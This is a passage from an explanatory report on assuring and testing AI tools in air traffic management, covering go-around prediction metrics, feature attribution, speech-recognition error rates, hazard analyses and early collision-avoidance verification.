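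In *AI for the Aviation Network* (February 2024), Cramet presented COAST as a EUROCONTROL service that builds models for individual airports, and named retraining at each airport as a remaining constraint. The coverage checks also have to be repeated at each airport, because a record of 149 clean landings at one is weak evidence about another with different winds and airlines. Cappellazzo later presented COAST as a way to calibrate the spacing tool but did not name any airport that used it.

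Time-based separation has spread more slowly than planned. According to the ATM Master Plan, only Heathrow used it in 2021, and seven more airports were due to follow by December 2023. By then, deployment was no longer legally required. Cappellazzo lists only Heathrow, Amsterdam and Gatwick as users, and includes Copenhagen and Istanbul, which were both due to start using it in 2023, among the airports with plans or an interest.

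The published results come from a different product, Intelligent Approach, which the British provider NATS developed with help from SESAR research. SESAR reports that the Dutch provider LVNL has also deployed it. NATS's *The history of Time Based Separation (TBS)* (2025) credits time-based separation at Heathrow with saving 1.5 million minutes of airborne holding over ten years, or about 410 minutes a day, and more than 100,000 tonnes of fuel. Since December 2024, Heathrow has also used wake separations tailored to each pair of aircraft. The reported savings show the benefit of time-based separation but are not evidence of COAST's error rates.

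Singapore is introducing a departure tool in stages. In February 2026, *The Straits Times* reported in *New tool to ensure safe aircraft separation being tested in S'pore* that the civil aviation authority was testing a countdown clock to replace controllers' calculations, which involve 49 combinations of aircraft and gaps of 60 to 180 seconds. The authority plans to add AI only in the next phase. By then it should have records of how the conventional tool performs, and could use them to set a target error rate for the AI version.

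## Go-around warnings, false alarms and explanations

In a go-around, a crew abandons the landing and climbs away. This happens about three times in every 1,000 approaches and is usually routine. It becomes demanding when another aircraft has just taken off from the same runway and the two climb along routes that cross. SafeOPS, a SESAR research project that published its main reports in 2022, tried to predict go-arounds early enough for tower controllers to prepare. A developer can make a landing-spacing tool safer by widening the gap between aircraft, but a go-around warning has no such cautious setting because missed go-arounds and false alarms both cause problems.

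### A test with 129 go-arounds

*Human interpretability framework for the selected user stories* (Hernández, Argerich and Beller, 2022) describes models trained on aircraft position broadcasts and airport weather reports from 2018 to 2020. The data cover 227,044 approaches to Munich, with 646 go-arounds, and 377,712 approaches to Frankfurt, with 1,237. The main models use gradient boosting, like the Zurich conflict detector. Separate models predict go-arounds at 8, 6, 4 and 2 nautical miles from the runway, using up to 152 inputs such as descent rate, wind, recent traffic and the flight's call sign.

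The team kept a fifth of the approaches for testing, which for Munich is about 45,400 approaches and 129 go-arounds. Recall is the share of go-arounds that the model predicts, and precision is the share of warnings that are correct. The counts below follow from the published percentages for Munich.

| Distance from the runway | Correct warnings | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
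| 8 nautical miles | 7 | 3 | 70% | 5% |
| 6 nautical miles | 10 | 1 | 91% | 8% |
| 4 nautical miles | 27 | 4 | 87% | 21% |
| 2 nautical miles | 44 | 6 | 88% | 34% |

These samples are small. With 27 correct warnings out of 31, the true precision at 4 miles could plausibly be between 70% and 96%. Under the zero-failure rule used for the braking system, showing with 95% confidence that precision exceeds 90% would require 29 warnings, all of them correct.

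Recall is low partly because the data include go-arounds that the tool is not meant to predict. Controllers order some go-arounds for reasons such as a vehicle blocking the runway, which cannot be predicted from the aircraft's speed or the weather, but these still count as misses. If they made up a third of all go-arounds (an invented share), recall at 4 miles would be 31% for the rest. A provider would need labels that separate these go-arounds from the others before it could set a sensible minimum for recall.

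In an earlier version of the data, noisy on-ground signals and separate flights with the same call sign had also produced false go-around labels. After the team corrected these errors, Munich's total fell from 773 go-arounds to 646, even though the number of approaches rose. The models' scores also fell slightly, and Hernández and colleagues suspect that the earlier models had been correctly predicting the false labels. An acceptance test on the old data would have given a model a higher score for recognising corrupt records.

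In *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, Beller, Humm and colleagues (2022) describe how the team inspected a sample of flights labelled as go-arounds to find any that were landings. To check for go-arounds mislabelled as landings, the team compared monthly totals with a service provider's own records, because searching hundreds of thousands of landings by eye was impractical. Both checks are needed, because the totals can still agree if the two kinds of error cancel out.

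### Why accuracy is useless for rare events

At 4 miles, the Munich model got 106 of the 45,400 test approaches wrong (102 missed go-arounds and four false alarms), an accuracy of 99.77%. As with the Zurich detector, a program that always gave the more common answer would score almost as well (99.72%), so an acceptance criterion of 99.7% accuracy would pass a tool that never gives a warning.

The false positive rate, the share of landings that trigger a false alarm, can mislead in a different way. An earlier model, in *Predicting airplane go arounds* (Figuet, 2020), caught half of all go-arounds with a false positive rate below 7%. Suppose an airport used a model that also caught half, with a false positive rate of exactly 7%, on 10,000 approaches, of which 30 ended in a go-around. The model would catch 15 go-arounds but raise about 700 false alarms on the 9,970 landings, so only about one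 warning in 48 would be right.

The general formula, for a go-around rate b, a recall r and a false positive rate f, is

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is 0.003, even a small f can produce far more false alarms than correct warnings. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the model would have to raise false alarms on no more than about one landing in 6,000.

Developers can trade recall for precision by moving the threshold, the predicted probability above which the tool gives a warning. The table shows this with invented figures for 100,000 approaches and 300 go-arounds.

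| Threshold | Go-arounds caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 7 | 90% | 20% | 99.75% |
| Middle | 105 | 105 | 50% | 35% | 99.70% |
| Low | 180 | 1,620 | 10% | 60% | 98.26% |
| No warnings at all | 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 99.70% |

The middle setting is no more accurate than never giving a warning, and the low setting is much less accurate. But the low setting catches three times as many go-arounds as the high one. The table alone can't determine which setting is best, because that depends on what a false alarm leads to in the tower.

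### What a controller does with a warning

The controllers whom SafeOPS consulted wanted a high threshold for go-around warnings. Abate and Humm (2022), in *Integrated risk framework*, report that controllers would rather treat a warning as "almost certain" than interpret a probability in the little time they have. The project therefore aimed for about 90% precision and accepted about 20% recall. If the tool showed low or middling probabilities, controllers wanted clear rules for responding to them.

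Some controllers would have been happy with a simpler tool that reliably detected a go-around once it had begun. Pilots fly and navigate before they talk, so their report may reach the tower several tens of seconds after the go-around begins, and in poor visibility the controller may not notice it sooner. Beller and colleagues concede that detection would be easier to implement and regulate than prediction, and they advise applicants to consider solutions without machine learning at the start.

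Beller, Özer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, ran simulations with five controllers to find out what they would do with a prediction. An aircraft waited to depart between two landings, and a simple radar display marked the next arrival as a predicted go-around. The researchers scripted the warnings so that each was true in some runs and false in others. When a warning was true, the arrival went around 0.9 nautical miles from the runway.

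| Warning given at | If the arrival was going to go around | If the arrival was going to land |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | Aircraft 1.93 nautical miles apart at nearly the same height; six instructions | Normal landing; three instructions |
| 2 nautical miles | Aircraft 2.07 nautical miles apart at nearly the same height; six instructions | Normal landing; three instructions |
| 4 nautical miles | More than 1,000 metres apart vertically; four instructions | Controller orders a go-around; four instructions |
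| 6 nautical miles | More than 1,000 metres apart vertically; five instructions; departure misses its gap | Normal landing; three instructions; departure misses its gap |

Without a warning, the two aircraft came closer than the required separation of 3 nautical miles horizontally or 300 metres vertically. A warning at 2 miles made no real difference, because the controller had already cleared the departing aircraft for take-off. When the warning came at 4 miles, that aircraft was on the runway but not yet cleared. The controllers kept it there, and because it blocked the runway, they had to send the arrival around whether or not the prediction was right.

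The model's scores are best at 2 miles, where the warning is useless. Choosing between the four models by precision and recall alone could easily favor the one with no operational value. At 6 miles the warning helps, but the Munich model gives it for only 8% of go-arounds. A criterion for this tool therefore has to cover the model and the controller together, for example by specifying how often they prevent a loss of separation and how many landings they give up to do so.

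Beller and colleagues suggest that a cost-benefit analysis could supply the minimum precision. If a correct warning brings benefit B and a false one does harm C, warnings are worthwhile when precision exceeds C / (B + C). If preventing one close encounter is worth three unnecessary go-arounds (an invented ratio), 25% precision is enough. This reasoning would justify requiring 90% only if a false alarm did nine times as much harm as a correct warning did good. The controllers, however, wanted high precision because they have no time to weigh a doubtful warning. This is a legitimate basis for a criterion, but a provider should test it in a simulator, since controllers who had practised with clear rules might cope with lower precision.

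SafeOPS's published precision also covers all approaches, but a warning helps only in dense traffic with poor visibility and crossing routes. Nobody knows how many of the 27 correct warnings at 4 miles came from such situations.

Once the tool is in service, its precision becomes hard to measure. If a controller responds to a false warning at 4 miles by ordering a go-around, the records show a correct prediction. Beller, Kurth and colleagues (2022), in *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept*, acknowledge that sorting outcomes into true and false after a controller has acted would require investigating each case in detail. A provider could avoid this by first running the tool with its warnings hidden from controllers. At Munich's rate of fewer than two warnings a week, collecting 29 warnings this way would take at least four months.

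The absence of a warning could also mislead controllers. Among the Munich approaches without a warning at 4 miles, about 2.2 in 1,000 still ended in a go-around, compared with 2.8 in 1,000 overall. A controller who assumed that an aircraft would land because there was no warning would be relying on almost no information. The project's reports say repeatedly that nobody should use the tool this way, and Abate and Humm consider such misuse highly unlikely because controllers always keep an alternative plan in mind. They add that the temptation would grow if recall improved. The simulation couldn't test for this misuse because the researchers left out go-arounds that the tool missed, and no controller used the tool long enough to form a habit.

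### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. SafeOPS used SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which is based on a rule from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives an average flight a 1% chance of a go-around. Adding only the information that this flight is descending fast raises the chance to 21%, and adding only that it is close behind another aircraft raises it to 11%. Adding both raises it to 61%. If the descent rate is added first, it contributes 20 points and the short gap contributes 40. If the gap is added first, it contributes 10 points and the descent rate contributes 50. Averaged over the two orders,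 the descent rate contributes 35 points and the gap 25, which together account for the whole rise of 60.

To calculate what the model would predict from the descent rate alone, SHAP must fill in the other inputs, usually with values from other flights. Some of the resulting combinations are impossible, such as a fast descent with another flight's slow loss of height, so the attribution partly describes how the model treats flights that could never occur.

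The software ranks the inputs overall by averaging the size of each one's share over many flights. Hernández and colleagues found that descent rate and the aircraft's energy (its combined speed and height) ranked high at 2 miles. At 8 miles, where aircraft that will go around still fly much like the others, wind speed ranked first and the models relied more on weather and traffic. This is plausible and may help explain why the early predictions are poor.

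At 4 miles from Munich, however, the call sign and the runway were among the top inputs. Hernández and colleagues suggest that the call sign may reflect how familiar an airline's crews are with the airport. Its high ranking may also be an accident of the data. A call sign usually identifies one scheduled service. With only about 517 go-arounds in the training set, the model could have memorised a few services that happened to have two or three each, which would not help it predict go-arounds under the next timetable.

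The project's other model, a recurrent neural network that reads the last 2 miles of the approach as a sequence, provides a rough check because it does not use the call sign or the runway. At 4 miles from Frankfurt it caught 26% of go-arounds, about the same as the gradient-boosting model's 25%. At Munich it caught 14%, compared with 21%. The call sign may have helped the gradient-boosting model at Munich, but the network also lacked the traffic inputs, so the comparison can't show whether the gradient-boosting model had memorised services. A direct test would score that model on flights whose call signs never appeared in training.

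The two kinds of model also ranked the shared inputs differently. Temperature was among the network's five most important inputs at both airports but was never in the top 20 for the gradient-boosting models. Both rankings could be right, because two models can reach similar scores while relying on different inputs. But a safety assessor asking whether temperature affects go-arounds would get two different answers. Hernández and colleagues warn against interpreting such rankings as causal.

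### What users asked for at each level of automation

The controllers in SafeOPS wanted explanations for training and for reviewing events afterwards, but not while handling traffic. Abate and Humm say that controllers would come to trust the tool mainly by seeing it proved right, with explanations in support. If crews had been reporting strong winds all day and the tool gave "wind" as its reason, controllers would be readier to believe it. But they would believe it just as readily if the explanation was wrong and the model had relied on the call sign.

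TAPAS, another SESAR project, studied transparency at Levels 1, 2 and 3 of the ATM Master Plan's automation scale, which is separate from EASA's. At Levels 1 and 2, the system gives increasing support but a person initiates every action. At Level 3, the system acts and the person monitors it. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues tested two prototypes in three-day exercises with Spanish operational staff.

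The first prototype planned traffic a day ahead. A neural network chose delays for individual flights to relieve overloaded sectors, and a decision tree trained to imitate the network supplied the explanations. At Level 2, flow managers had to accept or reject each plan. They wanted to see its effect on whole sectors and trace that effect to single flights. They also found that they couldn't accept only part of a plan, because one solution might relieve several sectors at once. At Level 3, they needed few explanations. They already trust a EUROCONTROL program that allocates delays automatically, because it solves the problem, even though they can't see how it works.

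The second prototype detected conflicts up to ten minutes ahead and proposed instructions such as a turn or a change of altitude. It displayed the conflict and the options, with no separate explanation component. Controllers found Levels 1 and 2 workable with this display. They wanted to see the flights involved, the time remaining, the predicted separation, one best solution with others on request, and the point at which the flight should return to its plan. More explanation would not have helped in the time available.

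Opinion on Level 3 was divided. Controllers feared losing their skills if they only monitored, and they wanted the system to alert them to its own malfunctions. In trials with deliberate malfunctions, they noticed every one and took over, but Valle and colleagues point out that these controllers were well trained and still had those skills. The trials therefore provide little evidence about how controllers would perform after years of monitoring.

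Demand for explanations was therefore greatest where a person had to approve a complicated plan and had time to study it, and it did not rise with automation. The flow managers wouldn't consult the details of how the algorithm reached its solution during operations, but they thought these details would probably be useful for training and certification. This matches EASA's distinction between explanations for users and explanations for engineers and assessors, who decide how much to test.

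### Whether explanations can reduce the testing

Supporters of explainability hope it will let testers skip whole categories of tests, as readable code does. If attributions showed that a go-around model used only speed, height and wind, testers might not need to repeat every test for each airline.

Attributions help to find missing tests. The call sign's high rank, for example, is a good reason to test the Munich model on a new timetable. But a low rank doesn't justify leaving a test out, because it doesn't show that the model ignores the input. Suppose one input moves the prediction by 60 points on one flight in 1,000 and has no effect on the rest. Its average effect is 0.06 points, so it ranks far below an input that moves every prediction by one point. A rare aircraft type could therefore rank near the bottom even if the model fails completely on it.

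Explanations of single predictions avoid the averaging, but each applies to only one flight. Using them to check that the model did not use the airline on 1,000 flights is another sampling test, with the same limits as testing the model's answers on 1,000 flights.

Different explanation methods can also give different results for the same model. Instead of using SHAP, an engineer can shuffle one input's values across all flights and measure how much worse the predictions become. The SafeOPS models receive the descent rate at several points along the approach, and these values are closely related. Shuffling one of them may worsen the predictions only slightly because the others contain much the same information, whereas SHAP divides the credit between them. An assessor who saw only the shuffling result might conclude that the descent rate hardly matters.

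An imitation such as the decision tree in TAPAS raises a further doubt, because its explanations describe the tree and not the network. Even if the two agreed on 95% of decisions, and the network made a bad decision in 2% of cases, all the bad decisions could be among the 5% where the two differed, leaving an investigator without an accurate explanation for any of them.

The most serious known flaw in the SafeOPS models was that they had learned from false go-arounds. Hernández and colleagues report finding the errors by reviewing results and exploring the data, and they don't credit the attributions. A developer with limited time might do better to spend it on checking labels than on attributions.

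### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which. Rudin also argued that, contrary to common belief, a well-built readable model is often about as accurate as an opaque one when the data are in columns with a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of previous offences. In one of Rudin's examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as accurately as a commercial program with secret workings.

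Go-around data are largely of this kind. Hernández and colleagues cut the inputs at 2 miles from Munich from 152 to 22, and the model still caught 42 go-arounds, down from 44, with nine false alarms, up from six. The smaller model is still too large a set of trees for anyone to follow, but the result suggests most of the useful information lies in a few measurements. Airlines also commonly require crews to go around if the aircraft is not stable by 1,000 feet, about 3 miles from the runway, so some of what the model has to learn is already a written rule. A short points system based on descent rate, speed, wind and the gap to the aircraft ahead would be a reasonable alternative to test against the model.

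Testers could check some properties of such a model by reading its formula, which they can't do with an opaque one. If the formula had no term for the airline, for example, two flights with the same measurements would get the same prediction whoever operated them. Testers would still have to measure precision and recall, because a readable formula can make wrong predictions and crews at different airlines may respond differently to the same measurements. The equations that EUROCONTROL uses to check its landing tool can also be read in this way, but their accuracy still has to be measured.

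The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate on some tasks. For go-arounds, a provider could measure the difference. If a points system caught 24 of the 129 test go-arounds at 4 miles, compared with 27 for the opaque model, the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance, and the provider would have little reason to prefer the opaque model. The objection is much stronger for raw images and recorded speech, where a single pixel or sound sample means nothing alone. Neural networks have far outperformed readable models on such data, so a provider that wants a computer to understand pilots' radio calls needs a source of assurance other than a readable model.

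## Speech recognition with requirements drawn from a hazard analysis

Controllers give most instructions by radio, and pilots read them back so the controller can catch misunderstandings. The controller often has to enter the instruction in the aircraft's radar label too, the block of text beside its symbol on the display. Speech recognition can fill in the label, highlight the aircraft that is calling, or warn of a wrong readback.

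Most such systems work in two stages. A neural network and a statistical model of likely word sequences turn the sound into words, then a second program extracts the callsign and the command. "Lufthansa two seven victor descend flight level two hundred" becomes an instruction for flight DLH27V to descend to about 20,000 feet. Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues tested the two stages separately in a trial with Vienna approach controllers (*Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels*, 2023, reprinted in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management*, 2023). The second stage got 99.1% of commands right from a perfect transcript, but only 92.1% from the output of the first stage. Most of the errors therefore came from the first stage, which relies on a neural network whose workings nobody can read.

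### Eight hazards and no safety target

Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment*, assessed four uses of the technology as part of a SESAR project:

- highlighting the aircraft whose pilot is speaking;
- highlighting the aircraft that the controller is addressing;
- listing the controller's commands in a separate window;
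- filling the controller's commands into the radar labels.

The team walked through each use with operational experts and found eight hazards. One is a long delay. In four, the display highlights no aircraft, or the wrong one, after either the pilot or the controller has spoken. In the other three, the system misses a command, shows a command that is wrong or that nobody gave, or puts a command in the wrong aircraft's label.

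Three controllers, the designers and safety experts then rated the hazards on a scale of five classes. The workshop participants put all eight hazards in the fifth class, "no immediate effect on safety", which has no limit on frequency. Accidents, the worst class, must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and significant incidents, the fourth class, less than once in 1,000.

This left the team without a failure budget like Pai's for the braking system, so it based the requirements on what controllers need to do their work. It drew fault trees, but used them to find causes and countermeasures rather than to calculate probabilities. To guard against wrong commands, for example, the team required a limit on the error rate, a button to reject an entry, and a way to switch the system off. The paper doesn't explain why the limits are 85% and 2.5%.

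| Measure | Requirement | Result in the Vienna trial |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers' commands recognised correctly | Over 85% | 92.5% |
| Controllers' commands recognised wrongly | Under 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Pilots' commands recognised correctly | Over 75% | Not tested |
| Pilots' commands recognised wrongly | Under 5% | Not tested |
| Output within 2 seconds of the end of the controller's transmission | 99.9% of transmissions | No measurement given; controllers rated timeliness 8.5 out of 10 |
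| Callsigns recognised correctly | None | 97.8% |
| Callsigns recognised wrongly | None | 0.6% |

The mild ratings rely on other safeguards. If the display highlights the wrong aircraft when a pilot calls, the controller may give that aircraft an instruction meant for the caller. The workshop expected the readback or a second controller, who plans the traffic, to catch the mistake, and considered the situation much like today's occasional mix-ups between similar callsigns. But in one of the project's two trials, a single controller did both jobs, as is usual at night in many centres. Mix-ups that are rare today could also become more common if the display prompts them.

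Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues placed the technology at Level 2A of EASA's scheme but did not assess it against EASA's objectives for trustworthy AI. They say the safety assessment must continue once the system is in service, using operational data.

### Why counting words is not enough

Developers usually score speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words the system replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number spoken. If the controller says "good morning" before the instruction to the Lufthansa flight, the transmission has 11 words. A system that drops the greeting still fills in the label correctly, despite a word error rate of 18%. Replacing "two hundred" with "one hundred" gives a rate of only 9%, but the altitude entered is 10,000 feet too low.

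Helmke, Shetty and colleagues, in *How to Measure Speech Recognition Performance in the Air Traffic Control Domain*, count each command as a single unit, which is correct only if its callsign, type, value and any conditions are all correct. A wrong or invented command counts as an error, and a command for which the system gives no output counts as a rejection. They also score callsigns separately.

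In their tests on recordings from Prague, one version of a system had a word error rate of 2.3% and recognised 96.5% of commands. A second version had a higher word error rate, 2.8%, but recognised slightly more commands, 96.6%. However, it recognised only 87.8% of instructions to fly directly to a named point, compared with 95.1% for the first version. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues guard against such differences by requiring similar recognition rates for all common types of command.

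Counting wrong commands still gives a wrong radio frequency the same weight as a wrong altitude. For *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss or misinterpret each kind of information. Altitude, runway and callsign got a weight of 1, heading 0.8, and speed and frequency 0.4. If altitude had 32% of an instruction's total weight and was the only element wrong, the instruction would still score 0.68 out of 1 in an ordinary weighted average. Chang and colleagues instead score each element 1 if it is right and 0.00001 if it is wrong, raise that score to the power of the element's share of the total weight, and multiply the results. The same instruction then scores about 0.02.

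On 200 outputs, this score correlated at 0.68 with controllers' ratings of what was acceptable, compared with 0.44 for a standard language score. The test used written transcripts, so it didn't measure the effects of noise or accents. The score is also harder to use as an acceptance criterion because few people could say what 0.8 means for safety. A simpler option would be for a provider to use the controllers' weights to set separate limits for wrong altitudes, wrong runways and wrong callsigns.

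### Two trials with different priorities

In November 2021, the Spanish provider ENAIRE and its partners simulated two en-route sectors near Madrid. They wanted almost no wrong callsigns, so the speech recognition system highlighted an aircraft only if it had recognised the complete callsign and found it in the flight plans. It recognised 84% of the controllers' callsigns and 67% of the pilots'. On recordings of real traffic, the figures were 87% and 49%.

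The speech recogniser got no callsign wrong, but the 77 pilot callsigns it recognised in real traffic show only that fewer than 3.8% of such highlights are wrong, by the zero-failure calculation used for the braking system. The two controllers who took part said they would accept an occasional wrong highlight in return for a higher recognition rate. The controllers consulted about go-around warnings wanted the opposite, probably because a false warning can lead to an unnecessary go-around.

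In the second trial, in late 2022, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the Austrian provider Austro Control looked for a compromise. Twelve controllers each handled simulated arrivals at Vienna in four 35-minute runs, two with speech recognition and two without. Recognised commands appeared in purple in the labels. The controller could accept, reject or correct them, and the system accepted them automatically after ten seconds without a response.

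The error rate of 2.4% met the limit of 2.5%, but a cautious assessor might not accept it as a pass. The rate for complete commands of all types was 2.8%, above the limit. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues say that the 2.4% covers only the 12,600 commands that appear in the labels. Ahrenhold and colleagues, reporting on the same trial, say that the figure covers every type of command but ignores details such as units. An acceptance criterion has to specify in advance which commands and which details count towards the error rate.

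Even on the narrower count, 12,600 independent commands would give a 95% upper bound of about 2.6%. The commands were not independent, because one speaker's errors tend to recur. Ahrenhold and colleagues found word error rates ranging from 0.7% for the best-recognised controller to 8.2% for the worst. The published requirements set no limit for individual controllers, so a provider could meet them with a system that works badly for one of its staff.

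### Comparing the system with manual entry

A rate of 92.5% is better than it looks for a safety-related system, because controllers also fail to make some of the entries themselves. In the runs without speech recognition, 617 of 6,320 commands were wrong or missing in the labels. That is 9.8%, but Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues give 11.6%, which would fit a total of 5,320 commands. The larger total is probably right, because the controllers spoke almost the same number of words with and without the system. With speech recognition, 219 of 6,400 commands (3.4%) remained wrong or missing. By either baseline, the error rate for the system and the controller together was about a third of the rate for the controller alone.

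This comparison is the strongest evidence in the assessment, and it fits the European test of whether a change leaves the service as safe as before. Its weakness is that it counts missing and wrong entries together. When the system misses a command, no purple value appears, which gives the controller a reason to look, but a wrong value has the same colour as a right one and looks just as plausible.

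The published rates imply that the system entered about 150 wrong commands and missed about 330. Nobody has published how many of the 219 errors left with speech recognition were wrong entries and how many were missing ones, or how the 617 manual errors divide. In an invented example that matches both totals, the manual errors are 600 missing entries and 17 wrong ones, and the errors left with speech recognition are 119 missing and 100 wrong. Wrong entries would then have increased nearly sixfold while total errors fell by almost two thirds.

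Whether a missing or a wrong entry is worse depends partly on what else uses the label. If nobody fills in a missed altitude instruction, the label may keep showing the previous one, so a missing entry can become a plausible wrong one. If the system puts an instruction in the wrong aircraft's label, the intended aircraft still follows the instruction its pilot heard. The assessment relies on monitoring software to detect that the other aircraft isn't following its label, which is possible only once the aircraft's behaviour visibly differs from the label.

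### How often controllers catch the errors

In Vienna, controllers corrected only about half of the system's errors, leaving 219 of the roughly 480 missed or wrongly entered commands uncorrected. This weakens the argument that a modest recognition rate is acceptable because the controller will correct the errors. The same controllers rated the quality of the information in the labels 8.8 out of 10 on average, so their satisfaction does not indicate how many errors they overlooked.

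The argument nevertheless holds for the total number of errors. If recognition fell to the required minimum of 85% and controllers kept correcting errors at the same rate, about 6.8% of commands would remain wrong or missing, which is still better than manual entry. But this result depends on how carefully controllers check. If they corrected only a quarter of the errors, 11.3% of commands would remain wrong or missing, which is worse than manual entry.

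Controllers would probably check less in service than in the measured runs, where each used the system for only 70 minutes and knew that researchers were recording the results. The system also accepts its output automatically after ten seconds, whether the controller has looked and agreed or was too busy to look. Controllers noticed every deliberate malfunction in the TAPAS trials described earlier, but a wrong digit in one label is much easier to overlook.

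Speech recognition cut the time controllers spent on manual entries from 12,700 seconds to 405 seconds in 14 hours of simulation. *The HAAWAII Framework for Automatic Speech Understanding of Air Traffic Communication* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the time between opening a menu and choosing a value. The figures therefore leave out the time a controller spends reading an entry and finding it correct, and the safety argument depends on that check.

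Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop trying to raise recognition from 92.5% to 95% or more and instead concentrate on drawing the controller's attention to doubtful entries. One way is to compare the label with data that the aircraft transmits. This seems right, since such a check doesn't depend on the speech recogniser or a person's vigilance. A validation exercise could also measure that vigilance by planting known errors and counting how many the controllers correct, with missing and wrong entries counted separately.

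### Accents, noise and new names

The Vienna trial covered arrivals to one runway, with no departures, emergencies or runway closures. Controllers spoke through good headsets to people playing pilots, and the system processed only the controllers' voices. Pilots' speech is harder to recognise. The Spanish recordings included crews from 29 airlines and 18 countries. Their varied accents and noisier transmissions help explain why the share of recognised pilot callsigns fell from 67% in the simulation to 49% in real traffic.

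Earlier research on public radio recordings had similar trouble. *Improving callsign recognition with air-surveillance data in air-traffic communication* (2021) reports a baseline system with a word error rate of 28% that got only 41% of callsigns completely right. Recordings can also cut off part of a transmission. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) treats clipped and noisy recordings as edge cases and describes a model that improves performance on them by up to 15%. An acceptance test should report results on such cases separately.

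The scope also has to include the data the recogniser receives. The Vienna system used surveillance data to list the aircraft in the area, and favoured their callsigns. Ahrenhold and colleagues found that without this list, correct recognition of commands fell from 92.1% to 66.9%, and errors rose from 2.8% to 22.1%. A provider would need to test what happens when the list fails or is out of date, and would probably need to switch the system off in that case. The list can also cause errors. Helmke, Shetty and colleagues describe how a clearly spoken "austrian two three one" can become "austrian three three one" when only the second flight is on the list. So if an aircraft is missing from the surveillance data, its instructions could be entered in another aircraft's label.

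A speech recognition system moved to different airspace has to recognise new names. In *Customization of Automatic Speech Recognition Engines for Rare Word Detection*, Bhattacharjee, Motlicek and colleagues (2023) applied a system developed for Vienna to the Celle sector, in the upper airspace over Germany. Its word error rate rose from 3.1% to 13.9%. The test recordings contained 443 mentions of waypoints, the named positions that aircraft fly to, and the system recognised 24 of them. Many waypoints have invented names such as KOSEK, which no general dictionary contains.

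The researchers then raised the probability that the system assigned to the local names, without retraining it on new speech. It now recognised 256 of the 443 mentions. But judging by their precision figures, the number of waypoints it reported wrongly rose from about 2 to nearly 20, and to about 35 when they combined two methods of adjustment. The change turned many missing outputs into correct ones and a few into plausible but wrong ones. A test of overall recognition would show only an improvement.

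Approval at one site is therefore weak evidence that a system will work at another, and it may not stay valid even at the original site. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that parts of the worldwide list of airline and waypoint names typically change every month, so a frozen model gets worse over time. A provider could seek approval for the updating procedure along with the model and, after each update, repeat a short test on the new names and on old names that resemble them.

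### Readback warnings and products in 2026

Checking readbacks is harder than filling in labels because the system has to interpret what both speakers say. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a readback monitor that uses a language model and gives the example of flight CCA 118. The controller told the flight to turn to heading 330, and the pilot read back "30" with the callsign CCA 1118. A simpler component of the monitor passed the readback as correct, but the language model identified it as wrong. In another example, the simpler component gave a false alarm because the pilot had used different words with the same meaning.

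A test set with many errors hides the false-alarm problem seen with go-around warnings. Chang and colleagues built 1,000 readbacks, 700 of which contain errors, and warn against using them to judge readiness for deployment. A monitor that caught 90% of wrong readbacks and falsely flagged 5% of correct ones would have 98% precision on this test set. If one readback in 100 were wrong in service (a rate invented for illustration), its precision would be only 15%.

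Products are arriving with little published evidence. The German company Rohde & Schwarz presented CERTIUM AI, developed with DLR, at a trade fair in Lisbon in 2026. According to the Finnish outlet ETN's *Tekoäly alkaa tulkita lentäjän ja lennonjohdon välistä radioliikennettä* (2026), the system updates labels and flags readback errors, but the report gives no accuracy figures. China described a different safeguard in *A Safety Protection System Based on Speech Recognition* (2026), a paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Its system compares the controller's spoken instructions with the aircraft's actual track and raises an alert if they disagree.

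Two planned US uses of Archer Aviation's ZEE model carry different risks. AVweb's *ForeFlight to Add AI-Powered ATC Transcriptions* reported in November 2026 that the model would transcribe radio calls for pilots in the cockpit. The feature was in initial testing, and the companies had released no accuracy figures. AVweb's *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology* reported in December that Midwest ATC, which runs control towers under contract to the FAA, intends to use the same model to search transcripts for incident investigations, quality reviews and training. An investigator can replay the recording before relying on a transcript, but a pilot who reads a wrong altitude on a screen may have only a few seconds to question it.

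## Proving properties of collision avoidance networks

An opaque model may still fail on inputs that fall between the test cases, however many there are. For some small neural networks, engineers can rule this out with a formal proof that the network gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated range. Researchers have tried many of the available methods on one set of networks, which tell an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks are a research prototype for onboard equipment, not an air traffic management system, but the same methods could be used on a ground tool that takes a few numbers as input.

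### A lookup table too large for the aircraft

Collision avoidance is the last protection against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and controllers' instructions, and it works mostly in the final minute (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). Airliners carry TCAS, which projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and applies a large set of if-then rules. Engineers can read these rules, but even a small change can have hard-to-predict effects on collision risk and the number of unnecessary alerts. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a precomputed table that scores every possible advisory for each situation, balancing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of an unnecessary alert.

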